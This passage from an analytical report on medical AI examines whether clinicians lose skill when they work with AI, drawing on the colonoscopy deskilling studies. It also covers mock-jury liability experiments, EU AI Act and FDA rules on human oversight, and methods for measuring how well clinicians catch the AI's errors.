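| MASAI | No, in the AI group | Yes | Yes | Yes, including interval cancers |
| PRAIM | Yes for the safety net, no for "normal" tags | Yes | Yes | Not yet for most women whom nobody recalled |
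| Korom and colleagues | Partly, in the notes before each check | Yes | Yes | Ratings for a sample, calls to some patients |
| Agweyu and colleagues | Partly, in the notes before each check | Yes | Yes | Treatment failure, expert ratings for a sample |
| Nanji: medication alerts | Yes, the original prescription | Yes | Yes | Expert ratings for a sample |
| Wong: first Epic model | No | Yes | Not the response to each alert | Yes |

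In the Kenyan studies, the notes only partly record the clinician's first judgement. By the time she enters a diagnosis, she may already have seen warnings about the history or the tests. An incomplete field may mean that she had not decided yet, rather than that she was wrong.

Outcomes are the hardest data to collect, because patients often have no further tests after a clinician rejects a warning. A screening programme can fill this gap by linking its log to a cancer registry two or three years later. Where no registry would show whether a warning was right, as in much of primary care, experts can review a random sample of accepted and rejected warnings and some cases that had no warning. They should judge what the patient needs before they see the AI's advice, which could otherwise influence them too.

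## Whether clinicians lose skill when they work with AI

Records of accepted and rejected advice show how well a clinician corrects the AI now, but not whether she will still be able to in five years. To overrule wrong advice, she usually has to know the right answer herself, and she keeps that ability by practising. Suppose the AI is wrong about 100 patients, and she would be right about 70 of them on her own. With an RSR of 0.6, she keeps 42 of those right answers. If years of working with the AI reduce the 70 to 50, she keeps only 30, even though her RSR is still 0.6.

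In Rosenbluth's newspaper report *¿La IA hace que los médicos se vuelvan peores?*, the physician Robert Wachter points out that new technologies have often made old skills obsolete without harm. The gastroenterologist Omer Ahmad replies that AI is different because it needs long-term human supervision. Developers train a program on data from a particular time, and its performance can decline as patients and equipment change. If a hospital relies on doctors to notice this decline, they need to be able to do the task without AI.

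### Losing a skill, never learning it, and looking less carefully

*Rethinking AI in clinical decision support* uses three terms from Berzin and Topol. Deskilling means losing an ability that a clinician already had. Never-skilling means that a trainee doesn't develop an ability because the AI does the work she would have learned it from. Mis-skilling means learning something false from the AI's errors.

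Deskilling is the easiest of these to detect, because an earlier test shows what the clinician could do. *AI as Teammate* (2026), a paper on medical training, also describes it as the easiest to treat, in principle, by restoring the practice that the AI displaced. A trainee who never learned the skill has no earlier score to compare with, so her teachers have to compare her with trainees who learned without AI.

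A clinician may also perform worse because she expects help. If she is used to software that marks every suspicious spot, she may search less thoroughly, even though she still has the skill to find them. Her performance should recover soon after she starts searching properly again, whereas a lost skill takes time to rebuild, so a single test without AI is not enough to distinguish the two problems.

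### The Polish colonoscopy study

In a colonoscopy, a doctor examines the large bowel with a camera and removes adenomas, growths that can develop into cancer. Nobody knows how many adenomas she misses, so hospitals measure her adenoma detection rate (ADR), the share of her colonoscopies in which she finds at least one. Patients of doctors with a higher ADR are less likely to develop bowel cancer later. The ADR is crude because a colonoscopy counts the same whether the doctor finds one of four adenomas or all four.

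Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that introduced ENDO-AID in November and December 2021. ENDO-AID is an Olympus program that marks suspected polyps on the screen. The 19 endoscopists had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies and averaged 27.6 years of experience. The researchers compared diagnostic colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before the program was introduced with those done without AI in the three months after. They excluded the first 100 procedures with the program at each centre.

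| | Before AI | After AI, without its help | After AI, with its help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colonoscopies | 795 | 648 | 734 |
| Adenoma detection rate | 28.4% | 22.4% | 25.3% |
| Adenomas per colonoscopy | 0.54 | 0.43 | |
| Advanced adenomas per colonoscopy | 0.062 | 0.063 | |

The unaided ADR fell by 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). After adjustment for patients' age, sex and alarm symptoms, such as bleeding or weight loss, the odds of finding an adenoma were 0.69 times their earlier level (0.53 to 0.89). The unadjusted ratio was 0.70, so these patient characteristics explain almost none of the fall.

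Budzyń and colleagues think that the endoscopists came to depend on the AI and became less motivated and less focused without it. They add that if the doctors in earlier trials of AI in colonoscopy alternated between working with and without it, using AI may have lowered their unaided adenoma detection rate (ADR) and made the AI look more useful than it was. In the Polish centres, the ADR was about 3 points higher with AI than without it, but about 3 points lower than before the centres introduced AI.

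### Other explanations for the fall

The low ADR with AI also supports a less worrying explanation, that the patients had changed or the endoscopists had less time for each one. Either change would have lowered the ADR both with and without AI. The study had no comparison group of endoscopists who never used AI over the same months, so it could not reveal such a change.

The mix of patients probably changed somewhat. On 1 January 2022, Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme, and the centres used the freed capacity for people on the waiting list. The number of diagnostic colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382. For the additional patients to account for the whole fall in the unaided adenoma detection rate, endoscopists would have to have found adenomas in only about 14% of them, half the earlier rate, assuming the other patients were like those seen before. A difference that large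 is unlikely, since patients in the two periods were of similar age and the later group included more men, who have more adenomas. A smaller difference could still explain part of the fall, and the investigators did not know the reason for the colonoscopy in more than a third of cases.

Rosenbluth suggests that the endoscopists may have paid less attention to each patient because they did about twice as many colonoscopies. But many of the extra procedures presumably replaced screening examinations, which the study did not count, so the total workload may have risen much less. The best check on attention would be withdrawal time, the time a doctor spends inspecting the bowel while pulling the camera back, but Budzyń and colleagues had no data on it.

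The centres were taking part in a randomised trial of AI for screening, and the system turned on or off automatically according to the date, so doctors could not choose which patients to use it for. This makes the patients with and without AI after its introduction reasonably comparable, but it does not make the patients before and after its introduction comparable.

The small number of endoscopists is a greater weakness. The five women's ADR fell from 37.5% to 22.4%, and the 14 men's fell from 25.2% to 22.4%. If all 19 had kept their earlier rates, they would have found adenomas in about 40 more patients. The five women account for about two thirds of that shortfall. Rates also fell the most at the centres where they had been highest. This could mean that the best endoscopists had the most skill to lose, or that some of them had three unusually good months by chance.

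*Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) reports another objection from the study's critics, that neither the number of adenomas per colonoscopy nor the number of advanced adenomas fell significantly. The objection about adenomas per colonoscopy is weak, because they fell by about 20%, almost the same proportion as the adenoma detection rate, and the fall narrowly missed statistical significance. Advanced adenomas, which are the most likely to become cancer, did not decline, but they are so rare that the study could have missed a similar fall.

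van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, a letter with the same title as the study, argue that clinicians may be moving their effort to other parts of the work. An endoscopist who leaves the spotting of polyps to the AI can concentrate on exposing the whole bowel wall and on deciding which growths matter. They consider this harmful only if the hospital fails to preserve the skills it needs when the AI is missing or wrong. In their reply to the letters, the Polish investigators describe their study as hypothesis-generating and call for trials to establish whether the effect is genuine.

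### Norwegian and Japanese results

*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) reports a Norwegian trial that followed 13 endoscopists through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with a program called GI Genius, and then after their clinics had taken the program away. The trial measured the share of colonoscopies in which the endoscopist found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres, rather than the adenoma detection rate (ADR).

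The six experienced endoscopists found such polyps in 28.3% of colonoscopies before using AI, 26.7% with it and 27.2% afterwards. The odds of finding one afterwards were 0.93 times the odds before (0.76 to 1.12). A lasting loss as large as the Polish estimate is therefore unlikely, but a fall from 28% to about 23% is still possible.

Pedersen and colleagues, who include one of the Polish study's investigators, point out that the Polish endoscopists were still using AI on other days. The decline may therefore disappear once they stop using AI altogether, which would suggest reduced attention more than lost skill. The Norwegian investigators could look for a temporary decline in their data by comparing each endoscopist's first few weeks without AI with later weeks.

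Both studies' findings about a lasting effect could also be correct. An endoscopist who searches less carefully will probably miss the smallest adenomas first, and the Norwegian measure excludes anything under 5 millimetres. The experienced Norwegian endoscopists may also have relied very little on the AI, since they found no more polyps with it than without it.

Okumura, Kudo and colleagues (2025, *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection*) studied one Japanese hospital from 2021 to 2023, when half of its endoscopy rooms had AI. They compared 2,356 colonoscopies with AI and 2,356 without it, matched for patient characteristics. In the rooms without AI, endoscopists who started with an adenoma detection rate (ADR) of at least 25% continued to improve, and the others showed no significant change. This is reassuring because the 53 endoscopists, like the Polish ones, alternated between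 working with and without AI. But three years of practice could have improved their skill and hidden some loss of skill caused by AI.

In *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy*, Henry and East (2026) suggest that the Japanese data show a different danger, that the AI distracts endoscopists with trivial growths. Invasive cancers made up 1.8% of findings without AI and 0.7% with it, and high-grade adenomas made up 4.6% and 3.0%. These percentages exaggerate the difference, because they appear to be shares of the lesions found, and endoscopists found many more small lesions with AI. In *Reply to Henry and East*, Okumura's team reports 79 high-grade adenomas without AI and 72 with it, which is almost no difference because the groups were of equal size.

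The difference in cancers, 31 without AI and 16 with it, is harder to dismiss. Okumura's team replies that these cancers averaged about two centimetres across, so AI would hardly have affected whether an endoscopist saw them. The team adds that the patients probably differed in ways the matching missed. Such differences seem more likely than endoscopists overlooking half of all large cancers, but only randomisation could rule out that endoscopists missed them.

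### Trainees and students

AI helped the seven less experienced Norwegian endoscopists while they used it, but there is no sign that it taught them anything lasting. They found polyps of at least 5 millimetres in 31.9% of colonoscopies before AI, 39.5% with it and 36.3% afterwards. The rate was higher afterwards than before mostly because three of the seven did very few colonoscopies in the final phase, which changed the group's average. The group found these polyps in 173 of the 476 colonoscopies in that phase, compared with the roughly 170 expected if each endoscopist had still found them at their original rate.

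The trial also cannot rule out never-skilling. The final phase came on average 17 months after the first, and trainees normally hope to improve in that time. However, Pedersen and colleagues cite a study by Schult and colleagues in which trainees' detection rates levelled off after 300 colonoscopies, so some of these endoscopists may have had little left to learn.

Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025) report in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* that endoscopists who had trained with AI did better on quality measures when they later worked independently than those who had trained conventionally. But the study was retrospective and included only six endoscopists, so one or two talented people could have produced the difference.

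Medical students can get a better answer from an LLM without learning to find it themselves. In *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI* (Hayden, Blanco and colleagues, 2026), 185 second-year students heard a lecture on AI and then worked on one patient case. They ranked possible diagnoses, consulted a chatbot and ranked them again. Accuracy rose for 65 students and fell for 26, with the largest gains among those who had done worst alone. Students whose accuracy changed in either direction said the AI had influenced them more than those whose accuracy stayed the same did. They apparently noticed that the chatbot had changed their minds without knowing whether it had helped. The exercise did not include a new case without the chatbot, so it does not show what the students learned. Kim and colleagues' simulation does not show what the junior embryologists learned either, because after catching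 up with their seniors they never ranked embryos again without the scores.

*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026) reports an experiment outside medicine that makes the comparison missing from the medical studies. People worked through 12 mathematics problems with or without an AI assistant, then did three more without one. Those who had used the AI solved fewer of the last three and gave up more often. Part of the gap may be due to differences in who remained in each group. More people seem to have dropped out of the group without AI, and people who could not do fractions could use the AI to get past the early problems.

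*Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026) summarises a study of high-school mathematics by Bastani and colleagues, which suggests that the effect of AI help on learning depends on its design. Students with unrestricted AI did better during practice than students who had never had it, but worse once it was removed. A tutor program that guided students step by step largely prevented this harm. A radiology trainee might learn more from software that prompts her to describe a shadow than from software that names the disease, but these experiments cannot show how much she would retain after months of practice on patients.

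### Safeguards for skill

Doctors can keep practising their unaided skills by regularly working without AI. Van de Sande and colleagues propose periods of routine work or simulation with the AI switched off, and separate checks of performance with and without it. Levartovsky and Kopylov, in another letter about the Polish study, recommend unaided sessions for trainees in particular. Neither letter cites a trial of such sessions. The endoscopists in the Polish study did almost half of their colonoscopies without AI after its introduction, yet their unaided adenoma detection rate still fell. If the AI caused the fall, regularly working without it was not enough to prevent that.

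Recording a judgement before seeing the AI's answer, a form of cognitive forcing, gives the clinician practice on every case and the hospital a continuous record of her unaided accuracy. Researchers have tested how it affects reliance, but the experiments by Fogliato and colleagues and by Schlicker and colleagues did not test whether it preserves skill over months. The method does not suit colonoscopy well, because the AI marks polyps while the doctor is still searching.

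*Designing Against Deskilling* (2026) tested feedback that encouraged learners to notice when they were leaving the thinking to an LLM. On a later test without AI, learners who had received this feedback did about as well as those who had never had AI. The feedback may therefore have prevented a loss of skill, but it did not make practice with AI more effective than practice without it.

Hospitals could also test skills directly, but routine results are a poor way to monitor one person. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in adenoma detection rate (ADR) from 28.4% to 22.4%, a hospital would need about 825 unaided colonoscopies by the same endoscopist before it introduced AI and 825 after. The Polish endoscopists averaged about 42 before and 34 after. Testing endoscopists on recorded examinations with known findings would give a clearer answer from far fewer cases, because the recordings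 can include many difficult lesions and everyone can be shown the same ones. But this would test only whether endoscopists recognise a lesion on screen, not how well they handle the camera or how carefully they search in routine practice.

### A trial that could settle the question

Budzyń and colleagues call for randomised crossover trials, in which each doctor works for a period with AI and a period without it. But if AI causes a lasting loss of skill, doctors who start with AI would carry that loss into their period without it. A trial in which one group works with AI and a separate group works without it avoids this problem.

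Investigators would first measure each endoscopist's adenoma detection rate without AI. They would then randomly assign the endoscopists, not the patients, to work with or without AI for at least six months. Afterwards, all the endoscopists would work without AI for several months, with patients randomly allocated to them. A difference between the groups that disappeared within days would suggest that the AI group had merely stopped searching carefully, while one that lasted for months would suggest lost skill. The investigators should also record withdrawal times and test the endoscopists on a set of recorded examinations at the start and end of the trial.

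Such a trial is feasible. If endoscopists' true detection rates vary with a standard deviation of 6 points and each does 100 colonoscopies in the final period, about 24 endoscopists per group would give an 80% chance of detecting a fall as large as the one seen in Poland. Adjusting for their earlier rates would reduce that number. A third group could use AI but work without it one day a week, to test the most common proposal for preserving skill.

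Trainees need a separate trial that starts before they have learned the skill. Investigators would randomly assign them to learn with or without AI, then compare their unaided work at the end of training. A programme that tested trainees only with AI could certify doctors who never learned to find an adenoma without it.

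## Surveys, liability and the rules on human oversight

European and American rules on medical AI rely on clinicians to notice when its advice is wrong. Surveys can show whether clinicians feel ready to do this, but not how well they do it. A doctor may sincerely report always checking the AI's output and still accept a wrong answer at the end of a long shift.

### What embryologists and doctors say about AI

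For *Use and understanding of AI in the ART laboratory*, Palmer, Paredes and colleagues (2024) asked clinical embryologists around the world 32 questions in July and August 2023, and 702 replied. Most viewed AI positively and were open to using it, but had reservations about ethics, jobs and their relationships with patients. Older embryologists worried less about AI's effects on their workplace. Femtech World gives preliminary figures from what appears to be the same survey, in which 61.5% were concerned that AI decisions are hard to interpret and 14.4% were not confident in using AI software.

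These answers predate the results of the iDAScore trial, and embryologists who volunteer for a survey on AI may be unusually interested in it. The answers are also little evidence of how embryologists behave when they use AI. In the later simulation by Palmer and colleagues, many embryologists changed their choice after seeing ERICA's ratings, without any significant net gain. Embryologists who truthfully report being confident with AI could still change their choices in this way.

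Doctors' opinions of AI are no better a guide to how they use its advice. In Agarwal and colleagues' chest X-ray experiment, few of the radiologists surveyed thought the program was inaccurate, yet radiologists gave its predictions far too little weight. In the first experiment by Vinas and colleagues, physicians' general views of AI did not significantly affect how often they gave the drug.

Surveys are more useful for things that only clinicians can report, such as whether they have time to check AI advice and whether they fear blame for overruling it.

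### How mock jurors judge a missed finding

That fear has some basis. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes an experiment by Michael Bernstein and colleagues in which more than 1,300 people, acting as jurors, read about a radiologist who had missed a brain bleed or a lung cancer and judged whether the radiologist was liable. The investigators varied whether an AI had also examined the image and what it had found. AZmed's *AI radiology reduces errors and transparency reduces lawsuits* gives the share of participants who held the radiologist liable.

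| | Brain bleed | Lung cancer |
|---|---|---|
| AI also missed the abnormality | 50.0% | 63.5% |
| AI flagged the abnormality | 72.9% | 78.7% |

The experiment had five versions of each case, so if the investigators divided participants evenly, about 133 people judged each version. The differences of 23 and 15 points would then each have a margin of error of about 11 points, which leaves the size of the effect uncertain but not its direction.

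The jurors' judgement may have been reasonable. A radiologist who dismisses a correct warning has had an extra chance to find the bleed, and if the AI missed it too, it may have been hard to see. But how seriously she should have taken the warning depends on how many of the program's warnings are false. When the investigators told jurors that half were false, the share who held the radiologist liable for the brain bleed fell from 72.9% to 48.8%, about the same as when the AI had also missed it. AZmed sells AI for radiology and uses this result to argue for openness about error rates, but AuntMinnie's *If AI finds an abnormality that a radiologist misses, who's at fault?* also reports that jurors were more lenient when told the error rates.

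Most AI flags in breast screening are false alarms. In MASAI, the AI gave about 120 of every 1,000 women its highest score, but doctors diagnosed cancer in only about 8 of every 1,000, either at screening or between rounds, so at least nine in ten of the highest scores were false alarms. A jury told only that the AI flagged the tumour doesn't know how often the same program flags healthy women.

Real jurors also hear witnesses and lawyers from both sides and deliberate together. Both vignettes were about missed disease, so they cannot show how jurors would treat a radiologist who followed a false alarm and sent a patient for a biopsy that injured her.

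The verdicts nevertheless suggest an incentive to order more tests. Suppose an AI flags a bleed on 100 brain scans that a radiologist considers normal, and three of the patients really have one. If she dismisses all 100 flags, three patients may come to harm, and each could point to a warning that she ignored. If she orders a second scan for everyone, 97 patients have an unnecessary scan, but few of them are likely to sue. A hospital might accept that many unnecessary scans to catch brain bleeds. In MASAI, however, recalling every woman with the highest score would have raised the recall rate from 2.2% to about 12%.

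Juries are more lenient with a radiologist who misses a bleed if the AI missed it too. Fear of a lawsuit therefore gives radiologists less reason to search scans the AI has cleared, which are the scans where omission errors happen.

Bernstein and colleagues then tested whether liability depends on when the radiologist sees the AI result. Radiology Business' *Medical malpractice and AI* reports that they randomly assigned nearly 300 mock jurors to two groups, both of which read about a radiologist who missed a brain bleed that the AI had flagged. The patient was left with irreversible brain damage. Nearly 75% found that the radiologist had failed in her duty of care when she had read the scan once, with the AI result available, compared with 53% when she had read it first without the AI and then again with it. AJMC (2026) notes that a second reading may not reduce liability when the AI misses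 the abnormality.

Hospitals that want to protect their radiologists may therefore have them record an answer before they see the AI's. But the second reading made the radiologist in the vignette look more careful without making her more accurate, and in the experiments by Fogliato and colleagues and by Schlicker and colleagues, answering first improved accuracy little or not at all. A recorded first answer could also count against a doctor. Neither mock trial tested a case in which she noted a bleed and then withdrew it because the AI found none, but the record would show that her first answer was right.

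### What the EU AI Act requires

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 places its strictest requirements, short of a ban, on "high-risk" systems. These include AI programs that are medical devices, or safety components of medical devices, if the device rules require an outside body to assess them. A general chatbot whose developer does not intend it for medical use would probably not count as high-risk, even if many doctors consult it.

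Article 14 requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. These overseers must be able to understand what the system can and cannot do, notice when it malfunctions, interpret its output, and override it or switch it off. The article also names automation bias, and in the text that the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces, the system must enable overseers "to remain aware of the possible tendency of automatically relying or over-relying" on its output, particularly if it makes recommendations for decisions that people will take.

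A clinician can be aware of automation bias and still follow wrong advice. Even the trained physicians in Qazi and colleagues' trial did much worse when the recommendations contained errors. A developer might satisfy the part of Article 14 on awareness of this bias with a paragraph in the manual. Article 26 requires hospitals and other users to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. Neither article specifies how many errors those people should catch.

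These duties do not yet apply to medical devices. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, which amended the Act in July 2026, set their start date at 2 August 2028. This is a year later than originally planned, according to Taylor Wessing's *Update AI-enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high-risk*. The European Commission had proposed in December 2025 to exempt medical devices from most of the Act, but Gleiss Lutz reports that Parliament and the Council agreed in May 2026 to keep them in.

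Many programs now in use may be exempt from the requirements for longer. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026) explains that if a developer has lawfully sold at least one unit of a model before the deadline, it can keep selling that model under the old rules as long as the design does not change significantly. Developers of medical AI often update their programs, as Vara did during PRAIM, so whether they keep the exemption will depend largely on which updates count as significant. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case, which could affect public hospitals.

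The amendments also allow the Commission to limit some of the Act's requirements, including Article 14, for products whose own safety rules already give equal protection. It must specify these exceptions by 2 August 2027. This power does not cover Article 26, so hospitals would still have to choose competent people even if the Commission relaxed the design rules for developers.

Developers and hospitals must already take measures to support the AI literacy of their staff, but under the amended text they don't have to guarantee any particular level. A hospital can therefore comply by offering a course, without testing whether staff who take it can recognise wrong advice.

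### What the US Food and Drug Administration expects

In the United States, whether decision support software counts as a medical device depends partly on whether a clinician can check its advice. A 2016 law exempts software that meets four conditions. *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), non-binding guidance from the FDA, interprets these conditions. The software must not analyse medical images or signals such as heart tracings. It must work with medical information, such as symptoms, test results and guidelines. It must support health professionals' judgement without replacing it. It must also let them independently review the basis for its recommendations, so that they do not rely primarily on those recommendations.

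A program that reads mammograms fails the first condition, so it remains a device even if it explains its results well. The same presumably applies to programs that score pictures of embryos. An LLM that suggests diagnoses from symptoms and laboratory results could avoid device regulation if it met the other conditions.

To allow independent review, the FDA recommends that developers explain in plain language how they built and tested the software, on which patients, and with what results. It also recommends that the software show the relevant facts about the patient, including missing or unexpected values. This is probably the most useful recommendation for a busy doctor. If the software shows that a patient has no kidney test on record, the doctor knows to check kidney function before accepting a suggested dose.

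The guidance defines automation bias and describes errors of both commission and omission. It says the bias increases when a decision is urgent, because the clinician has too little time to consider other information. Software for time-critical decisions therefore cannot meet the fourth condition. A program that predicts a patient's future risk of heart disease may be exempt, but one that predicts a heart attack or similar event within the next 24 hours remains a device. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) points out that the FDA still has not said when a decision counts as time-critical.

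Urgency is only part of the problem, because the radiologists in Agarwal and colleagues' experiment had no time limit and still combined the AI's predictions badly with their own judgement. In other experiments, explanations and citations often failed to expose the AI's errors. A developer could follow all of the FDA's recommendations without showing that clinicians can tell when the software is wrong, although the guidance says that some developers may need to test usability. The exemption therefore removes FDA review from some of the software that depends most on clinicians to check it, without requiring anyone to measure how well they do so.

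### Whether human oversight protects patients or shifts blame

Ben Green, who studies algorithms and public policy at the University of Michigan, argues that people are mostly unable to oversee algorithms in the way that policies require, and that the promise of human oversight makes it easier for institutions to adopt flawed algorithms. A hospital might justify buying a program that performs poorly for some groups of patients by saying that a doctor always makes the final decision.

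*The EU AI Act looks to implement human oversight* describes Green's alternative of making the institution responsible for oversight. The institution would have to justify and evaluate the AI system, then submit it to democratic review and approval. Applied to a hospital, this would mean that a doctor's review could count as a safeguard only if the hospital had evidence that its doctors catch the AI system's errors.

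Madeleine Clare Elish, a researcher on technology and society, uses the term "moral crumple zone" for a situation in which a human operator takes the blame for the failure of a system she had little control over. The term comes from the crumple zone of a car, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the passengers. A radiologist could end up in this position if her schedule leaves 16 seconds for each mammogram that the software has tagged as normal. If she misses a tumour, the hospital can say that the final decision was hers.

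The AI Act may not prevent this. *Automation bias in the AI Act* argues that the Act focuses too much on developers, because automation bias is caused by both the design of the software and the context in which people use it. A developer does not decide, for example, how many images a radiologist has to read in an hour. The paper also discusses how hard it would be to enforce a requirement that people be aware of automation bias. An inspector who finds the bias mentioned in a manual still cannot check whether a doctor had it in mind when she accepted a diagnosis.

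Defenders of human review can reply that clinicians have information the software lacks. In Agarwal and colleagues' experiment, radiologists did better when they had the patient's clinical history, which the AI had not used. In the Kenyan clinics, the software flagged an injection as a problem, but the clinician knew why the vomiting patient needed it. Patients can also ask a doctor to explain a decision and can complain about her to the licensing body.

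The argument from context is strong when the clinician has information that the software lacks, but much weaker when both have only the same image. The argument from accountability holds only if the clinician had a realistic chance to find the error. Otherwise, the hospital has someone to blame, but patients are no safer. Much of the disagreement therefore depends on how many of the AI's errors clinicians correct and how many of its right answers they reject, both of which a hospital can measure.

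### How a department could measure oversight

Suppose a department has logged its clinicians' first answers, the AI's advice, the final decisions and the outcomes for 1,000 cases. The AI was wrong in 50 of them. The clinicians' first answers were right in 70% of those 50 cases and in 80% of the other 950.

| First answer and advice | Cases | Finally right |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 760 | 760 |
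| Only AI right | 190 | 124 |
| Only clinician right | 35 | 23 |
| Both wrong | 15 | 0 |
| Total | 1,000 | 907 |

The clinicians kept their answer in 23 of the 35 cases where they were right and the AI was wrong, so their RSR is about 65%. With only 35 cases, the margin of error is about 16 points. The RAIR is also about 65%, but it comes from 190 cases, so its margin is only about 7 points. Both margins would be wider if a few clinicians made most of the errors.

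With an RSR of 65%, the clinicians caught only 23 of the AI's 50 errors, or 46%, because RSR excludes the 15 cases in which their own answer had also been wrong. They also rejected the AI's advice in 66 cases where it was right. They gave 907 right answers with the AI, compared with the 795 they would have given alone, but the AI alone would have been right in 950 cases. Having clinicians review the AI's advice might still be worthwhile if the 23 corrected errors were missed cancers and the 66 rejected answers led only to extra tests. A department that tracked only RSR could not make this comparison.

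The department would need about 10,000 cases, of which about 350 would be informative, to reduce the margin of error on the RSR to 5 percentage points. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in RSR from 65% to 50%, it would need about 4,900 cases before the fall and another 4,900 after it. Even a large department may need years to collect that many cases, and longer if the correct diagnoses take time to emerge.

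There are far too few cases to judge individual clinicians. If ten clinicians share the 35 cases, each has three or four. A clinician whose true RSR is 65% and who has four such cases has about a one in eight chance of keeping her right answer in at most one of them. If a manager disciplined her for that result, it would mostly be for bad luck.

Test cases provide answers sooner. For every 100 real cases, the department could add one archived case that the program is known to have got wrong. These errors should be the program's own, not invented ones. As soon as the clinician answered, the software would tell her it was a test, so that no patient's record changed. Over 10,000 real cases, this would add 100 AI errors. Clinicians would be right on their own in about 70 of them, which gives a margin of error of about 11 percentage points.

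Too many test cases would make clinicians unusually alert. One test per 100 cases would raise the error rate clinicians see only slightly, from 5% to about 6%. But if the program were wrong in 0.5% of real cases, the same number of tests would triple the rate. The department would then have to use fewer tests and wait longer for a result, or accept that clinicians may do better on the tests than in their ordinary work.

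The department needs to check separately whether clinicians have enough time to review the AI's advice and enough authority to reject it. It can compare how long clinicians spend on a case with how long a proper check takes. If accepting the advice takes one click and rejecting it requires a written explanation, the software discourages disagreement. The department can also look at how often a senior colleague reverses a clinician's decision to overrule the AI, and how often the senior colleague is right.

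A department could use an anonymous questionnaire to ask clinicians how often they had accepted AI advice they doubted, and why. If they say they had no time to check, the department can shorten the worklist. If they say they were afraid of being blamed, a written promise to support clinicians who record a reasonable objection might help, but more training in automation bias will not help much.

The department should also decide in advance how it will respond to a poor result. For example, it could stop counting the clinician's review as a safeguard if clinicians correct fewer than half of the errors in the test cases. It would then have to add a second reader, use the program only for patients on whom it performs well, or stop using it.
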